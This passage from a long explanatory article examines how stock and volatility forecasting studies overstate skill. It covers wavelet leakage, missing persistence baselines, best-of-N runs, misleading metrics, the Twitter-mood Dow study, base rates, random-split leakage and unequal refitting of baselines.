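The HackerNoon blog post *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders help*, about a model of this kind, describes a similar result with real data. An LSTM without wavelets correctly predicted the direction of a stock index slightly more than 50 per cent of the time. Applying a wavelet transform to the whole series raised accuracy to the mid-to-high 60s, but applying it separately at each time step lowered accuracy to below 50 per cent.

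The most careful experiment comes from outside finance. *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction* (Jiang, Wu and Chen, 2024) tested three ways of splitting a series into components, one of them a wavelet transform, on six natural series, including wave height, wind speed and temperature. Splitting the whole series at once cut forecast errors sharply, by 91.4 per cent in one case. When the split used only data from before each forecast, the networks did slightly worse than an LSTM without components. A plain LSTM did beat persistence on these natural series, so the size of the effect may not carry over to prices.

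Wavelet denoising remains in use. *WaVeFuse*, a forecasting model for share indices released in September 2026, sets its wavelet thresholds on training data only and cites Bhandari and colleagues among the precedents for denoising in this way. This prevents one kind of leakage, but if a filter then processes the whole test period in a single pass, each smoothed price still depends on later prices.

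### No persistence forecast, and the best of N runs

The second practice is leaving out the persistence forecast, which repeats the last known close. This does not change a model's RMSE, but it makes an LSTM with an RMSE of 54 look good beside a plain RNN with 56, even though persistence scores 53. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a price is a random walk, moving unpredictably each day, persistence is the best possible forecast, and any model that appears to beat it has done so by chance.

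Charts can make a poor forecast look accurate. A persistence forecast is the actual price line shifted one day to the right, and on a chart covering several years the two lines nearly coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical distance, which can be large on a day when the price jumps. They recommend plotting forecasts against actual values, without a time axis.

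The third practice is to train the same network many times and report only the best run. Each run gives a slightly different network because training starts from random weights. The single-layer LSTM in the table averaged an RMSE of 54.06 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the runs follow a bell curve, the best of 30 has, on average, an RMSE about two standard deviations below the mean, or about 52.9. A paper that reported only that run could truthfully say that its LSTM beat persistence.

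The six single-layer RNN layouts had average scores between 56.16 and 58.79, but the best of their 180 runs scored 52.99. Picking that run requires the test prices, so its score is in-sample.

### Whether an RMSE of 55 really becomes 34

Sitaula and Opitz write that the three practices together can make an RMSE of about 55 points appear to be about 34. This example is illustrative, since all their reported results come from tests against real prices, not smoothed ones. They estimate that smoothing removes 10 to 20 points and that reporting the best run removes 1 to 3, which would lower 55 to between 32 and 44, so 34 is close to the most extreme case.

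The size of the smoothing effect is believable, since the three-day average above removes 14 to 22 points. But smoothing also lowers the error of the persistence forecast, so a model with an error of 34 on smoothed prices may be no better than persistence on the same prices. The apparent improvement of 30 to 40 per cent arises only when someone compares 34 with the persistence error of 53 on real prices.

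The audit therefore does not establish why earlier papers reported lower errors. Sitaula and Opitz did not rerun the 2022 study by Bhandari and colleagues, and they do not claim that it used any of the three practices. An older paper may also have a low RMSE because the index was lower.

### Why RMSE in index points does not travel

The RMSE of a persistence forecast is the typical size of the daily move in points. A typical move of 1 per cent is 15 points when the index stands at 1,500 and 50 points when it stands at 5,000. Had the S&P 500 been a third lower from 2021 to 2025, with the same percentage moves, persistence would have had an RMSE of about 35 instead of 53. An article published in 2022 can't have tested its model on the rally of 2023 to 2025, so an RMSE in the thirties could be no better than persistence. At the same index level, a turbulent year also produces larger errors than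 a calm one.

Dividing a model's RMSE by the persistence forecast's RMSE on the same days removes both problems. Forecasters call one version of this ratio Theil's U, and a value below 1 means the model beat persistence. The single-layer LSTM's ratio is 54.06 ÷ 53.16 = 1.017, so it did slightly worse than persistence.

Some papers report a Theil's U below 1. *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (2026) does so for each of the 20 large US companies whose next-day close it forecasts. Its MAPE ranges from 0.42 per cent for Walmart to 1.10 per cent for Exxon Mobil, at least partly because the shares themselves differ, since oil prices drive Exxon's.

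The same paper reports a directional accuracy of 63 per cent for Exxon Mobil and 78 per cent for Walmart. If forecasts and returns follow bell curves centred on zero, 78 per cent requires a correlation between them of about 0.77, so the model would explain about 59 per cent of the daily variation in Walmart's return. Other studies of daily returns find nothing close to this. The model may be a real exception, but leakage also tends to produce accuracy this high, so a reader should want an independent test on new data before accepting the result.

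### Why correlation and R-squared are near 1

Persistence's correlation of 0.9973 with the actual close says little about skill, because the index moved much further over the four test years than it did in a day. When two series have the same variance s², and D is the average squared difference between them, their correlation is

correlation = 1 − D ÷ (2 × s²)

For persistence, D is 53.16², or about 2,826. A correlation of 0.9973 then implies that the closing levels had a standard deviation of about 720 points. The R-squared is 1 − (53 ÷ 720)², or about 0.995, the same as for the steadily climbing share in the earlier example.

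Much worse forecasts also score well. If daily moves are independent, a forecast that repeats the close from 20 trading days earlier has an RMSE of about 238 points, but its correlation with the actual close is still about 0.95 and its R-squared about 0.89. Correlation also ignores any constant error, so a forecast that was 500 points too high every day could have a correlation of 0.9973.

Papers nevertheless present such values as evidence of skill. *Deep learning approach for stock closing price prediction* reports an R-squared of 0.9941 for an LSTM and calls it a sign of strong accuracy. Qiu, Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Forecasting stock prices with long-short term memory neural network*, smoothed past prices with wavelets and reported values above 0.94 for the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index. Both papers used different data from the 0.995 persistence result, so their scores cannot be ranked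 against it. But without a persistence score for the same days, neither paper's results show that the model learned anything beyond the latest price.

### "Accuracy" as 100 minus MAPE

If accuracy were calculated as 100 minus MAPE, persistence would score 99.18 per cent on the S&P 500 test, the best single-layer LSTM 99.16 per cent, and the worst of the 24 network layouts 99.08 per cent. All of these scores look nearly perfect and almost identical.

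Halder (2022), in *FinBERT-LSTM*, defines accuracy as 100 per cent minus the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). He trained three networks on the Nasdaq-100 index from October 2020 to September 2022. One also used the mood of *New York Times* articles, as scored by the language model FinBERT. Its MAPE was 1.41 per cent, which he reports as an accuracy of 98.59 per cent. An LSTM without the news had an accuracy of 98.54 per cent, and a simpler network had 98.23 per cent.

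Halder compared the three networks only with one another. Persistence would also have scored 98.59 per cent if the Nasdaq-100's daily moves followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent, because the average size of a move would then be about 0.8 times that figure. Such a standard deviation is quite possible in a turbulent year such as 2022. The formula also makes improvements look small. The network with news had a MAPE 20 per cent lower than the simpler network's, but its "accuracy" was only 0.36 percentage points higher.

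In *Predicting Stock Prices with FinBERT-LSTM*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the same formula and a similar network, and reported a MAPE of 4.5 per cent and an "impressive accuracy score of 0.955". Persistence, which predicts that each close will equal the previous one, would have an error that large only if daily moves had a standard deviation of about 5.6 per cent, which would be extraordinary for a large company. The network was therefore probably much less accurate than persistence, although 95.5 per cent sounds high.

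Papers that report the MAPE itself can make a similar mistake. *DSE Stock Price Prediction using Hidden Markov Model* (2023) describes MAPEs of 1.03 and 1.37 per cent for one company's share price as "quite excellent", on the ground that anything below 5 is acceptable. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one cannot tell whether a MAPE of 1 per cent is good or bad without comparing it with a benchmark.

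### When metrics disagree about the winner

Metrics can also rank the same forecasts differently. In the S&P 500 test, Lasso had a lower RMSE than ordinary least squares (54.63 against 54.83) but a higher MAPE (0.864 against 0.848 per cent). RMSE squares each error before averaging, so it gives more weight to large errors.

RMSE and directional accuracy can disagree much more. In this invented example, an index closes at 5,000 on the day before the test, and two forecasters predict each of the next five closes after seeing the one before it.

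| Day | Actual close | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,012 | 4,998 | 5,040 |
| 2 | 5,004 | 5,014 | 4,977 |
| 3 | 5,019 | 5,007 | 5,049 |
| 4 | 5,009 | 5,021 | 4,989 |
| 5 | 5,015 | 5,007 | 5,039 |
| RMSE | | 11.4 | 26.0 |
| Directional accuracy | | 20 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 100 minus MAPE | | 99.8 per cent | 99.5 per cent |

Forecaster A has a lower RMSE than Forecaster B because all of A's forecasts stay near the previous close, even though only its day 3 forecast has the right direction. Forecaster B gets every direction right but predicts moves three to five times too large. The persistence forecast, which doesn't predict direction, has an RMSE of 10.7, lower than both.

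A trader who bought the index when a forecaster predicted a rise, and bet against it when the forecaster predicted a fall, would have gained 51 points over the five days by following B and lost 21 by following A, before costs. B would also have had the lower RMSE, at 1.9, if someone had known to shrink its predicted moves to 30 per cent of their original size.

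## Twitter mood and the Dow Jones index: 87.6 per cent accuracy on a few weeks of data

Directional accuracy avoids the problem that makes forecasts of price levels look nearly perfect. But each test day gives only one right or wrong answer, so chance can strongly affect the score in a short test. One of the best-known high scores, 87.6 per cent for the Dow Jones Industrial Average (an index of 30 large US companies), comes from a test of 15 days.

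The 87.6 per cent figure comes from *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010), a preprint that attracted wide press coverage. A journal published a revised version in 2011. By April 2017 that version had 2,514 citations on Google Scholar, according to *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017), a re-examination of the study.

### Tweets, moods and a neural network

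Bollen and colleagues collected about 9.85 million public tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008. They kept tweets in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "I'm", and dropped any with links. For each day, they used word lists from OpinionFinder, an existing program, to calculate the ratio of positive to negative tweets, and their own tool, GPOMS, to measure six moods (Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy). GPOMS extends the 72 words of a psychological questionnaire to 964 related terms.

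Next they used a Granger causality test, on data up to 3 November, to check whether any of these seven daily series helped to predict the Dow. The test compares two regressions. One predicts the day's change in the index from its changes on the previous few days, and the other also uses the mood on those days. If the mood data improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the mood "Granger-causes" the index, which means only that it helps to predict the index.

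The researchers ran this test 49 times, using one to seven days of past data for each of the seven series. Four tests had p-values below 0.05, all for Calm, with two to five days of data. If the series had no predictive value, about 2.5 of the 49 tests would have p-values that low on average. The four tests also overlap, because the test with three days of mood data includes the two days used in the previous one. The lowest p-value was 0.013. Even if the researchers had tried only one lag for each series, seven independent series with no predictive value would have produced at least one p-value that low about 9 per cent of the time.

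Finally, Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network that adjusts its own structure as it learns. It forecast the Dow from the index's values on the previous three days, with or without mood scores for the same days. The training data ran from 28 February to 28 November 2008, about 190 trading days, and the test ran from 1 to 19 December, 15 trading days. They chose these test dates because the index had stabilised and there were no unusual social or cultural events, which nobody could have known in advance.

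They tried eight combinations of inputs. The table adds the number of correct days that each accuracy implies.

| Inputs added to past values of the Dow | Correct days out of 15 | Directional accuracy | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 73.3 per cent | 1.94 per cent |
| Positive against negative mood | 11 | 73.3 per cent | 1.95 per cent |
| Calm | 13 | 86.7 per cent | 1.83 per cent |
| Calm and Alert | 9 | 60.0 per cent | 2.03 per cent |
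| Calm and Sure | 7 | 46.7 per cent | 2.13 per cent |
| Calm and Vital | 9 | 60.0 per cent | 2.05 per cent |
| Calm and Kind | 11 | 73.3 per cent | 1.85 per cent |
| Calm and Happy | 12 | 80.0 per cent | 1.79 per cent |

People quote both 86.7 and 87.6 per cent for this result, but 87.6 is impossible on a 15-day test, because 13 correct days make 86.7 per cent and 14 make 93.3. It is probably 86.7 with two digits swapped. The preprint has 87.6 in its abstract and 86.7 in its table. In the journal version, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2011) corrected the abstract but left 87.6 in the paragraph on statistical significance.

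### What 13 correct days out of 15 can show

The 95 per cent confidence interval for 13 correct days out of 15 is about 62 to 96 per cent, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. For the network without mood data, which got 11 days right, the interval is 48 to 89 per cent. These intervals assume that the days are independent and that nobody picked the score for being high.

Most real forecasting skill is far too small to detect in 15 trading days. If a model's true accuracy is 55 per cent, its expected lead over a coin toss takes about 400 trading days, more than a year and a half, to reach two standard errors.

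Bollen and colleagues calculated that guessing by coin toss would get exactly 13 of 15 days right with probability 0.32 per cent. The usual calculation also counts 14 and 15 correct days, which raises the figure to 0.37 per cent. To allow for the possibility that they had picked a lucky period, they calculated the chance of such a score in at least one of the about 10.9 periods of this length in their data, which was 3.4 per cent. They concluded that luck was an unlikely explanation.

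That calculation leaves out the choice among eight sets of inputs. If eight people each guessed 15 coin tosses, the probability that at least one of them would get 13 or more right is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁸, or about 3 per cent. Allowing for the choice of period as well gives 1 − (1 − 0.0037)^(8 × 10.9), or about 28 per cent. This rough figure would be lower if the eight networks tended to be right on the same days, and higher if the researchers had tried other settings that they did not report. Lachanski and Pav note that, by Bollen and Mao's own account, GPOMS went through many versions.

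The 87.6 per cent score is therefore in-sample in one respect, because the best of the eight networks was chosen using the test results. Bollen and colleagues reported the results for all eight, so readers can correct for this selection.

The claim that mood improves the forecast should be tested against the network without mood data, not against a coin. That network was right on 11 days, and adding Calm raised the total to 13. If the two networks disagreed on only two days, the one with Calm was right on both, which would happen by luck one time in four. If they disagreed on four or six days, luck would produce a lead of at least two days with probability 31 or 34 per cent respectively. The study therefore gives very little evidence that Twitter mood helped, even if the network itself had some skill.

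### The re-examination

Lachanski and Pav bought from Twitter all surviving tweets from 2007 and 2008 that matched the original search phrases. They estimate that the purchase covers 90 per cent of the original data; users had deleted the rest. They could not rebuild Calm exactly because Bollen and colleagues had not published the algorithm. The original article also does not explain how 9.85 million tweets were reduced to the 342,255 in the causality tests.

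They made two substitutes for the Calm series from lists of calm and anxious words, one using a standard sentiment program and the other counting words. They concentrated on the word-count series because it looked more like the published graph of Calm. The table compares p-values from the causality tests.

| Days of past data | Original Calm, February to November 2008 | Word-count series, same period | Word-count series, July 2007 to November 2008 |
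|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the original period, the substitute mood series had some predictive value, with one p-value below 0.05 and the others below 0.1. When Lachanski and Pav added seven months of earlier data, no p-value was below 0.12. These p-values overstate the evidence for the mood series, because Lachanski and Pav tried three ways of handling weekend tweets and reported the lowest p-value each time.

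Lachanski and Pav regard this as a sign of data snooping, meaning that the choice of period or algorithm produced the result. Bollen and colleagues gave no reason for starting in late February 2008, although Lachanski and Pav say that Bollen's team had access to earlier tweets. But the pattern would also fit an effect that exists only in a crisis. Lachanski and Pav cite research that found most of the predictive power of news sentiment in recessions, but they had no tweets from after 2008 to test this explanation.

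In a more direct forecasting test, they trained models on data up to 3 November 2008 and tested them on the next 40 trading days, through the end of the year. This period includes the original 15 days.

| Model and training data | Accuracy without mood | Accuracy with mood |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from July 2007 | 60.0 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| Non-linear, from July 2007 | 67.5 per cent | 57.5 per cent |
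| Linear, from February 2008 | 60.0 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Non-linear, from February 2008 | 50.0 per cent | 55.0 per cent |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The highest score, 27 days out of 40, belongs to a model without mood data, and the best of eight coins, each tossed 40 times, would do at least as well about 14 per cent of the time. Forty days is too short a test to detect a small benefit from mood, but the results make a benefit as large as the original headline suggested unlikely.

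Lachanski and Pav also examined a possible leak of future data. To plot the moods on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues subtracted from each day's score the average of the days before and after it. Suppose people are calmer on days when the market rises, but mood doesn't predict the market. A rise tomorrow then raises tomorrow's calm score, which raises the average and lowers today's adjusted score, so today's adjusted score is negatively correlated with tomorrow's market change. With four days on each side, and with the market and noise contributing equally to the mood scores, the correlation is about −0.08.

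According to the 2011 article, the neural network used unadjusted scores, so this leak doesn't explain the 86.7 per cent. Bollen and colleagues did not specify which scores they used in the causality tests. When Lachanski and Pav adjusted their own series in the same way, it did not predict the Dow in the original period, so a leak in those tests remains only a possibility.

### The authors' response and the fund

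Lachanski and Pav write that they contacted Bollen and colleagues repeatedly from 2012 and received no meaningful response. The closest thing to a reply was a review of an earlier critic's letter to the journal. According to mathbabe's 2015 blog post *Academic publishing versus retraction*, two reviewers saw merit in the letter, but the editor rejected it after another, hostile review that carried the name of one of the study's authors.

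One commenter on the post defended that review's argument that random p-values would not gather in a single column of the table, as the p-values did for Calm. This is a fair objection to treating the 49 tests as independent, but the overlap between tests explains part of the clustering.

Derwent Capital Markets, a London firm that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, set up a hedge fund to trade on Twitter sentiment. VentureBeat's *Twitter fueled hedge fund bit the dust but it actually worked* reported that the 40-million-dollar fund closed after one month with a return of 1.86 per cent, better than the market and the average hedge fund. Its founder said the firm had decided to build an online trading platform instead. The platform also failed, and the firm's assets sold at auction for about 120,000 pounds, against a guide price of 5 million.

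One month is too short to judge a trading strategy, but the return is far below what the headline accuracy implies. If an index moves by 0.8 per cent on an average day, a trader who is right on 86.7 per cent of days gains about 0.59 per cent a day before costs, or 13 per cent in a month. This assumes that the trader stakes all the money on the signal and is right equally often on large and small moves. Neither may have been true of Derwent. After the closure, Bollen said in BuzzFeed News' *Will Twitter Ever Be Able To Predict The Stock Market?*, "We're still establishing that these effects actually exist".

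### Base rates

A longer test alone does not make directional accuracy comparable, because the base rate, which is the score to beat, differs between test sets. Bollen and colleagues did not report the base rate for their 15 days, but it was at least 53.3 per cent, because at least eight of any 15 days must move in the same direction.

Wang, Cui and Li (2025), in *Trend-encoded Probabilistic Multi-Order Model*, tested several models on nine share indices, with about 300 test days for each. They reported that rising days made up 51.2 to 59.9 per cent of the test set, depending on the index. The table shows what an accuracy of 59.9 per cent would mean on five of these sets.

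| Test set | Share of rising days | Lead of a model with 59.9 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 51.2 per cent | 8.7 points |
| Shanghai Composite | 53.2 per cent | 6.7 points |
| Dow Jones | 56.5 per cent | 3.4 points |
| S&P 500 | 58.9 per cent | 1.0 point |
| Nasdaq Composite | 59.9 per cent | 0 points |

With 300 days, the standard error of an accuracy is about 2.9 points. The lead on the Nikkei set would be three standard errors, which is good evidence of skill. On the Nasdaq set, predicting "up" every day would match the score.

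Some of the models predicted the same direction every day. In one of the study's two set-ups, two models scored 59.9 per cent on the Nasdaq with an AUC of 0.500 and an F1 score of 0.749, which are the scores for always predicting "up". Three others scored 40.1 per cent with an F1 score of 0, so they must have predicted "down" every day. The gap of almost 20 points between the two groups does not reflect a difference in forecasting skill.

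Wang and colleagues describe their data as roughly balanced and conclude that their model is more accurate than its rivals. It averaged 56.2 per cent over the nine indices, but always answering "up" would have averaged about 55.5 per cent. With some 2,700 test days, the standard error is about 1 point, and probably more because share indices tend to move together, so the lead is too small to count as evidence of skill. Always giving the most common answer can score even higher with three-way labels, where one class may cover most of the cases.

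The base rate can also change between periods for the same index. In the study's data for the Shenzhen index, the share of rising days was 44.8 per cent in the second validation period and 56.2 per cent in the test period. The accuracy of a model that always predicted "up" would have risen by more than 11 percentage points between the two periods.

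## Unequal data: random splits and baselines that are not refitted

A model's score also depends on which data the researchers trained it on. The score can rise because training days lie right next to the test days, or because the researchers refitted the model on fresh data more often than the model it is compared with.

### A Bitcoin model with 94 per cent accuracy

In *The Effect of Data Types' on the Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Tanrikulu and Pabuccu (2024) predicted the direction of Bitcoin's daily closing price, using 2,455 days of data from September 2014 to June 2021. They put a random 25 per cent of the days (614) in the test set and trained a nearest-neighbour model on the rest. The model labels each test day by a vote among the most similar training days. Over ten random splits, its accuracy averaged 94.1 per cent and ranged from 92.3 to 95.9. The base rate was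 54.4 per cent.

The text describes the label as the up or down movement of the daily close, but the printed formula compares today's return with yesterday's. The text is probably right, because 54.4 per cent of days are labelled "up". That share fits a price that rose over seven years, whereas a day's return is higher than the previous day's only about half the time. The label therefore covers a single day, and the labels of neighbouring days do not overlap.

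The inputs for consecutive days overlap because they include 14-day moving averages, which share 13 of their 14 days. The other inputs are the number of tweets about Bitcoin, the volume of Google searches and further indicators calculated from past prices. For the 94 per cent result, the researchers reduced each input to "up" or "down".

Overlapping inputs alone cannot explain the score, because copying the label of an adjacent day would be right only 50.4 per cent of the time if daily moves are independent. Tanrikulu and Pabuccu also tested their models on the 60 days after their main data ended, and accuracy was still between 93.3 and 96.7 per cent. The random split has therefore not been shown to be the cause.

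A likelier cause is that the inputs and the label describe the same day, since the formulas for both use the close of day t. One input is a flag based on the relative strength index, which compares recent gains with recent losses. In the software library that the researchers used, this index rises exactly when the day's close is above the previous one. When the index is between 30 and 70, the flag records whether it rose, so it matches the label. The index would be in that range on about 82 per cent of days if it followed a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation given in the paper.

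Pabuccu, Ongan and Ongan (2020), in *Forecasting the movements of Bitcoin prices*, had used the same kind of label and indicators, also with no lag in the formulas. If the researchers applied a lag that the formulas omit, 94 per cent accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.98 between the forecast and the next day's return. Using same-day prices as inputs can be harmless when readers know about it. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) uses the day's opening price as an input and presents its results as forecasts made after the market opens.

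### How a random split leaks

A random split inflates accuracy far more when each label covers many days. Suppose the label is whether the price will be higher in 20 trading days. The label for day 100 depends on the returns of days 101 to 120, and the label for day 101 depends on those of days 102 to 121, so the two labels share 19 of their 20 days.

With a random 25 per cent of days in the test set, the probability that both neighbours of a test day are also in the test set is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent of test days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. (The match with the Bitcoin model's accuracy is a coincidence.)

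Even on random prices, a model can then score well by copying the label of the adjacent training day. If daily returns are independent, two adjacent 20-day returns have a correlation of 19/20, or 0.95. For bell curves centred on zero, the probability that both have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(0.95) ÷ π = 0.90

so copying is right about 90 per cent of the time. The model does not need to know the dates. Slow-moving inputs, such as a 50-day average price, are nearly identical on adjacent days, so the most similar training day is often the day before or after. On future dates the same model would be right half the time.

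Random splits can make forecasts look accurate even on simulated data with no signal. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. When Li shuffled the days first, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes, which would give a directional accuracy of about 60 per cent. When each part was an unbroken stretch of time, the correlation was 0.004. Both methods trained on the same amount of data from after the test days, so the difference came from how close the training days were to the test days. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), models tuned on white noise looked successful in 36.4 per cent of cases under shuffled validation, against 9.2 per cent in a walk-forward test.

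### The same models under both splits

Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, measured the effect on 49,799 real news articles, which they used to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next trading day. They compared ten random splits with a chronological split of the same size, in which they trained on articles from before April 2025 and tested on those from June 2025 onwards. Their metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual directions, which is 0 for any model that always gives the same answer.

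| Model | Random splits | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from titles, logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Word counts and 31 other variables, gradient-boosted trees | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| MiniLM (a small language model), random forest | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| FinBERT, unchanged, logistic regression | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| FinBERT, retrained on the articles | 0.112 | 0.064 |

If rises and falls were equally common and the model predicted each equally often, a coefficient of 0.178 would mean an accuracy of 58.9 per cent, and 0.033 would mean 51.7 per cent. Xue and colleagues put the accuracies in many published studies of news and share prices in the high 50s to mid-60s, close to the first figure.

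The split also changes the ranking. MiniLM with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) does much better than the unchanged FinBERT under random splits but worse under the chronological one. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a ship's fuel use, found a similar reversal, in which tree-based models lost their lead when the test period came after the training period.

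The ratios between the two columns range from 1.1 to 6.5, but Xue and colleagues warn against relying on them, because a ratio becomes very large when the chronological score is close to zero. Leakage also explains only part of the gap, because news and markets change. A model can therefore do worse on later data even without leakage, and a random split hides that decline.

Some skill remained for articles about mergers and acquisitions, where a simple word-count model had a coefficient of 0.138 on 786 later articles (95 per cent interval 0.066 to 0.205). Refitting the model with the validation data included reduced the coefficient to 0.068, and the result did not hold for US news from 2009 to 2020.

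### Remedies and what they cost in data

The simplest remedy is a chronological split, in which every training day comes before every test day. However, the score then comes from one recent period, which may be unusually calm or turbulent, and the model is not trained on the latest data.

A walk-forward test covers more periods. In the rolling form, a researcher might train on days 1 to 1,000 and test on days 1,001 to 1,250, then train on days 251 to 1,250 and test on days 1,251 to 1,500. In the expanding form, also called anchored, training always starts on day 1. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Robert Pardo's work from 1992 onwards with introducing the method for trading rules. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) uses the rolling form, with 1,000 days for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing.

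The drawback is that nobody can test on the first window. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), each round uses 500 days for training, 60 for choosing a model, 20 as a gap and 125 for testing. The first round therefore needs 705 days, and each further round needs another 125. The dataset has 1,161 days, enough for four rounds (1,080 days) but not five (1,205), so the tests cover 500 days, or 43 per cent of the data.

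Neither method removes overlapping labels at the boundary. If the label covers 20 days and the test starts on day 1,001, the label for day 981 depends on the close of day 1,001. Purging fixes this by dropping the training observations whose labels overlap the test period, here days 981 to 1,000.

Purging can require dropping only a few days of data. Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026), in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, forecast the average variance of the next five days. From a 1,008-day window, they used 803 days for fitting, purged 5 and used 200 for validation. After choosing the model's size, they refitted it on all 1,008 days, which was safe because every label was complete by the forecast date.

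An embargo is a further gap after the test period. Researchers need it when some training data come after the test data, as in cross-validation, because inputs such as moving averages on the days just after the test period include prices from that period. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) drops five days on each side of the test block. Walk-forward studies such as *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* also use the word embargo for a gap before the test.

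The table compares the methods on 2,455 days, the length of the Bitcoin data, with an imaginary 20-day label.

| Method | Training days per model | Days tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random 75/25 split | 1,841 | 614, scattered |
| Chronological 75/25 split, 20 days purged | 1,821 | 614, the latest |
| Rolling walk-forward test, 1,000-day window, 250-day tests, 20 days purged | 980 | 1,250 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, 20 days purged on each side, 20-day embargo | at least 1,904 | 2,455 |

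Purged cross-validation looks best in both columns, but most of its models train partly on the future. Li proved that for any method that trains each model only on data from before its test data, the share used to train the first model and the share tested cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. A researcher who tests on 40 per cent of the data can therefore train the first model on at most 60 per cent. Expanding the training window before each of four equal test blocks raises the average training share to 75 per cent.

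An embargo makes future data in the training set less harmful if past market conditions stop affecting prices quickly, but it cannot help if the market has changed permanently. Researchers still disagree about which validation method to prefer. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a 2024 comparison in which a form of purged cross-validation limited overfitting better than other methods, although walk-forward tests remain the usual way to simulate real trading.

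The gaps exclude a lot of data when labels are long. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) has two 140-day gaps in each round, a total of 280 days, compared with 252 days for validation and testing combined. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) ranks shares by their returns over up to 90 days and leaves another 90 days between the end of the last training label and the first forecast. For the longest label, the newest training example is therefore at least 180 trading days old.

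Researchers can also undermine a chronological split by building input sequences before dividing the data, because some sequences then contain data from both sides of the split. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examines this error in LSTMs.

### A simple volatility model, refitted every day

The age of a model's training data matters as well as its position. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, studied forecasts of realised volatility, which measures how much a share's price moved during a day. They calculated it as the logarithm of the sum of squared five-minute returns. Their baseline was the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a regression with three main inputs:

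tomorrow's volatility = c + b₁ × today's + b₂ × average of the past 5 days + b₃ × average of the past 22 days

They first varied how often they refitted this baseline and how many days of data they used, on 1,445 US shares from 2016 to 2021. It did best when they refitted it every day on two and a half to four years of data, and clearly worse with even two or five days between refits. This is surprising, because five new days change less than 1 per cent of a 630-day window, so the coefficients should barely move. Perhaps the forecasts between refits also used older volatility figures, which would make them worse whatever the coefficients were.

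They then compared the baseline, refitted daily on the latest 630 days, with four kinds of machine-learning model. The test covered 460 days from January 2022 to late 2023. The table shows average results when all models also had the VIX, the index of expected volatility, as an input. QLIKE is a loss that penalises a forecast more for being too low than for being too high by the same factor. Lower is better in the first two columns. The last column gives the share of stocks for which a statistical test, based on QLIKE, could not exclude the model from the best group.

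| Model | Mean squared error | QLIKE | In the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, weighted least squares | 0.425 | 0.313 | 85.5 per cent |
| HAR, ordinary least squares | 0.419 | 0.332 | 38.6 per cent |
| Lasso regression | 0.435 | 0.320 | 70.9 per cent |
| Random forest | 0.460 | 0.344 | 49.0 per cent |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.473 | 0.344 | 48.4 per cent |
| Neural network | 0.568 | 0.571 | 36.4 per cent |

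The weighted baseline beat all four machine-learning models on both metrics, but the ordinary version lost to Lasso on QLIKE. The baseline's win therefore depends on how it is estimated as well as how often it is refitted.

The comparison is also unequal, but in the baseline's favour. Audrino and Chassot trained the machine-learning models once, on data from 2016 to 2020, and tuned them on 2021. By the end of the test, the newest data used to train them was almost three years old, while the baseline had been refitted 460 times. They did not refit the machine-learning models because of the computing time. Fitting the neural network once for a single share took about 25 seconds, so 460 refits would take about three hours per share, or about half a year for all 1,445 shares on one machine. All 460 refits of the baseline took less than two seconds per share.

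Audrino and Chassot argue that earlier studies found machine learning superior because of poor refitting schedules. Their main example is a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, who refitted both the HAR model and its rivals only every 250 days, although HAR takes so little computation to fit that a researcher has no reason to refit it so rarely. Audrino and Chassot did not rerun the earlier studies with better schedules, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Their sample also contains only the 1,445 of 6,061 shares that traded throughout the nine years of data, which leaves out companies that failed or were acquired.

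Appiah and colleagues ran a more equal test in 2026. They gave a linear regression and gradient-boosted trees the same 18 inputs and refitted both every month, for 21 funds and shares from January 2020 to October 2026. With a rolling window of 1,008 days, the trees' QLIKE loss was 0.088 higher than the regression's. With all data since 2004, it was still higher, but only by 0.013. Using only the shorter window would have greatly overstated how bad the trees were.

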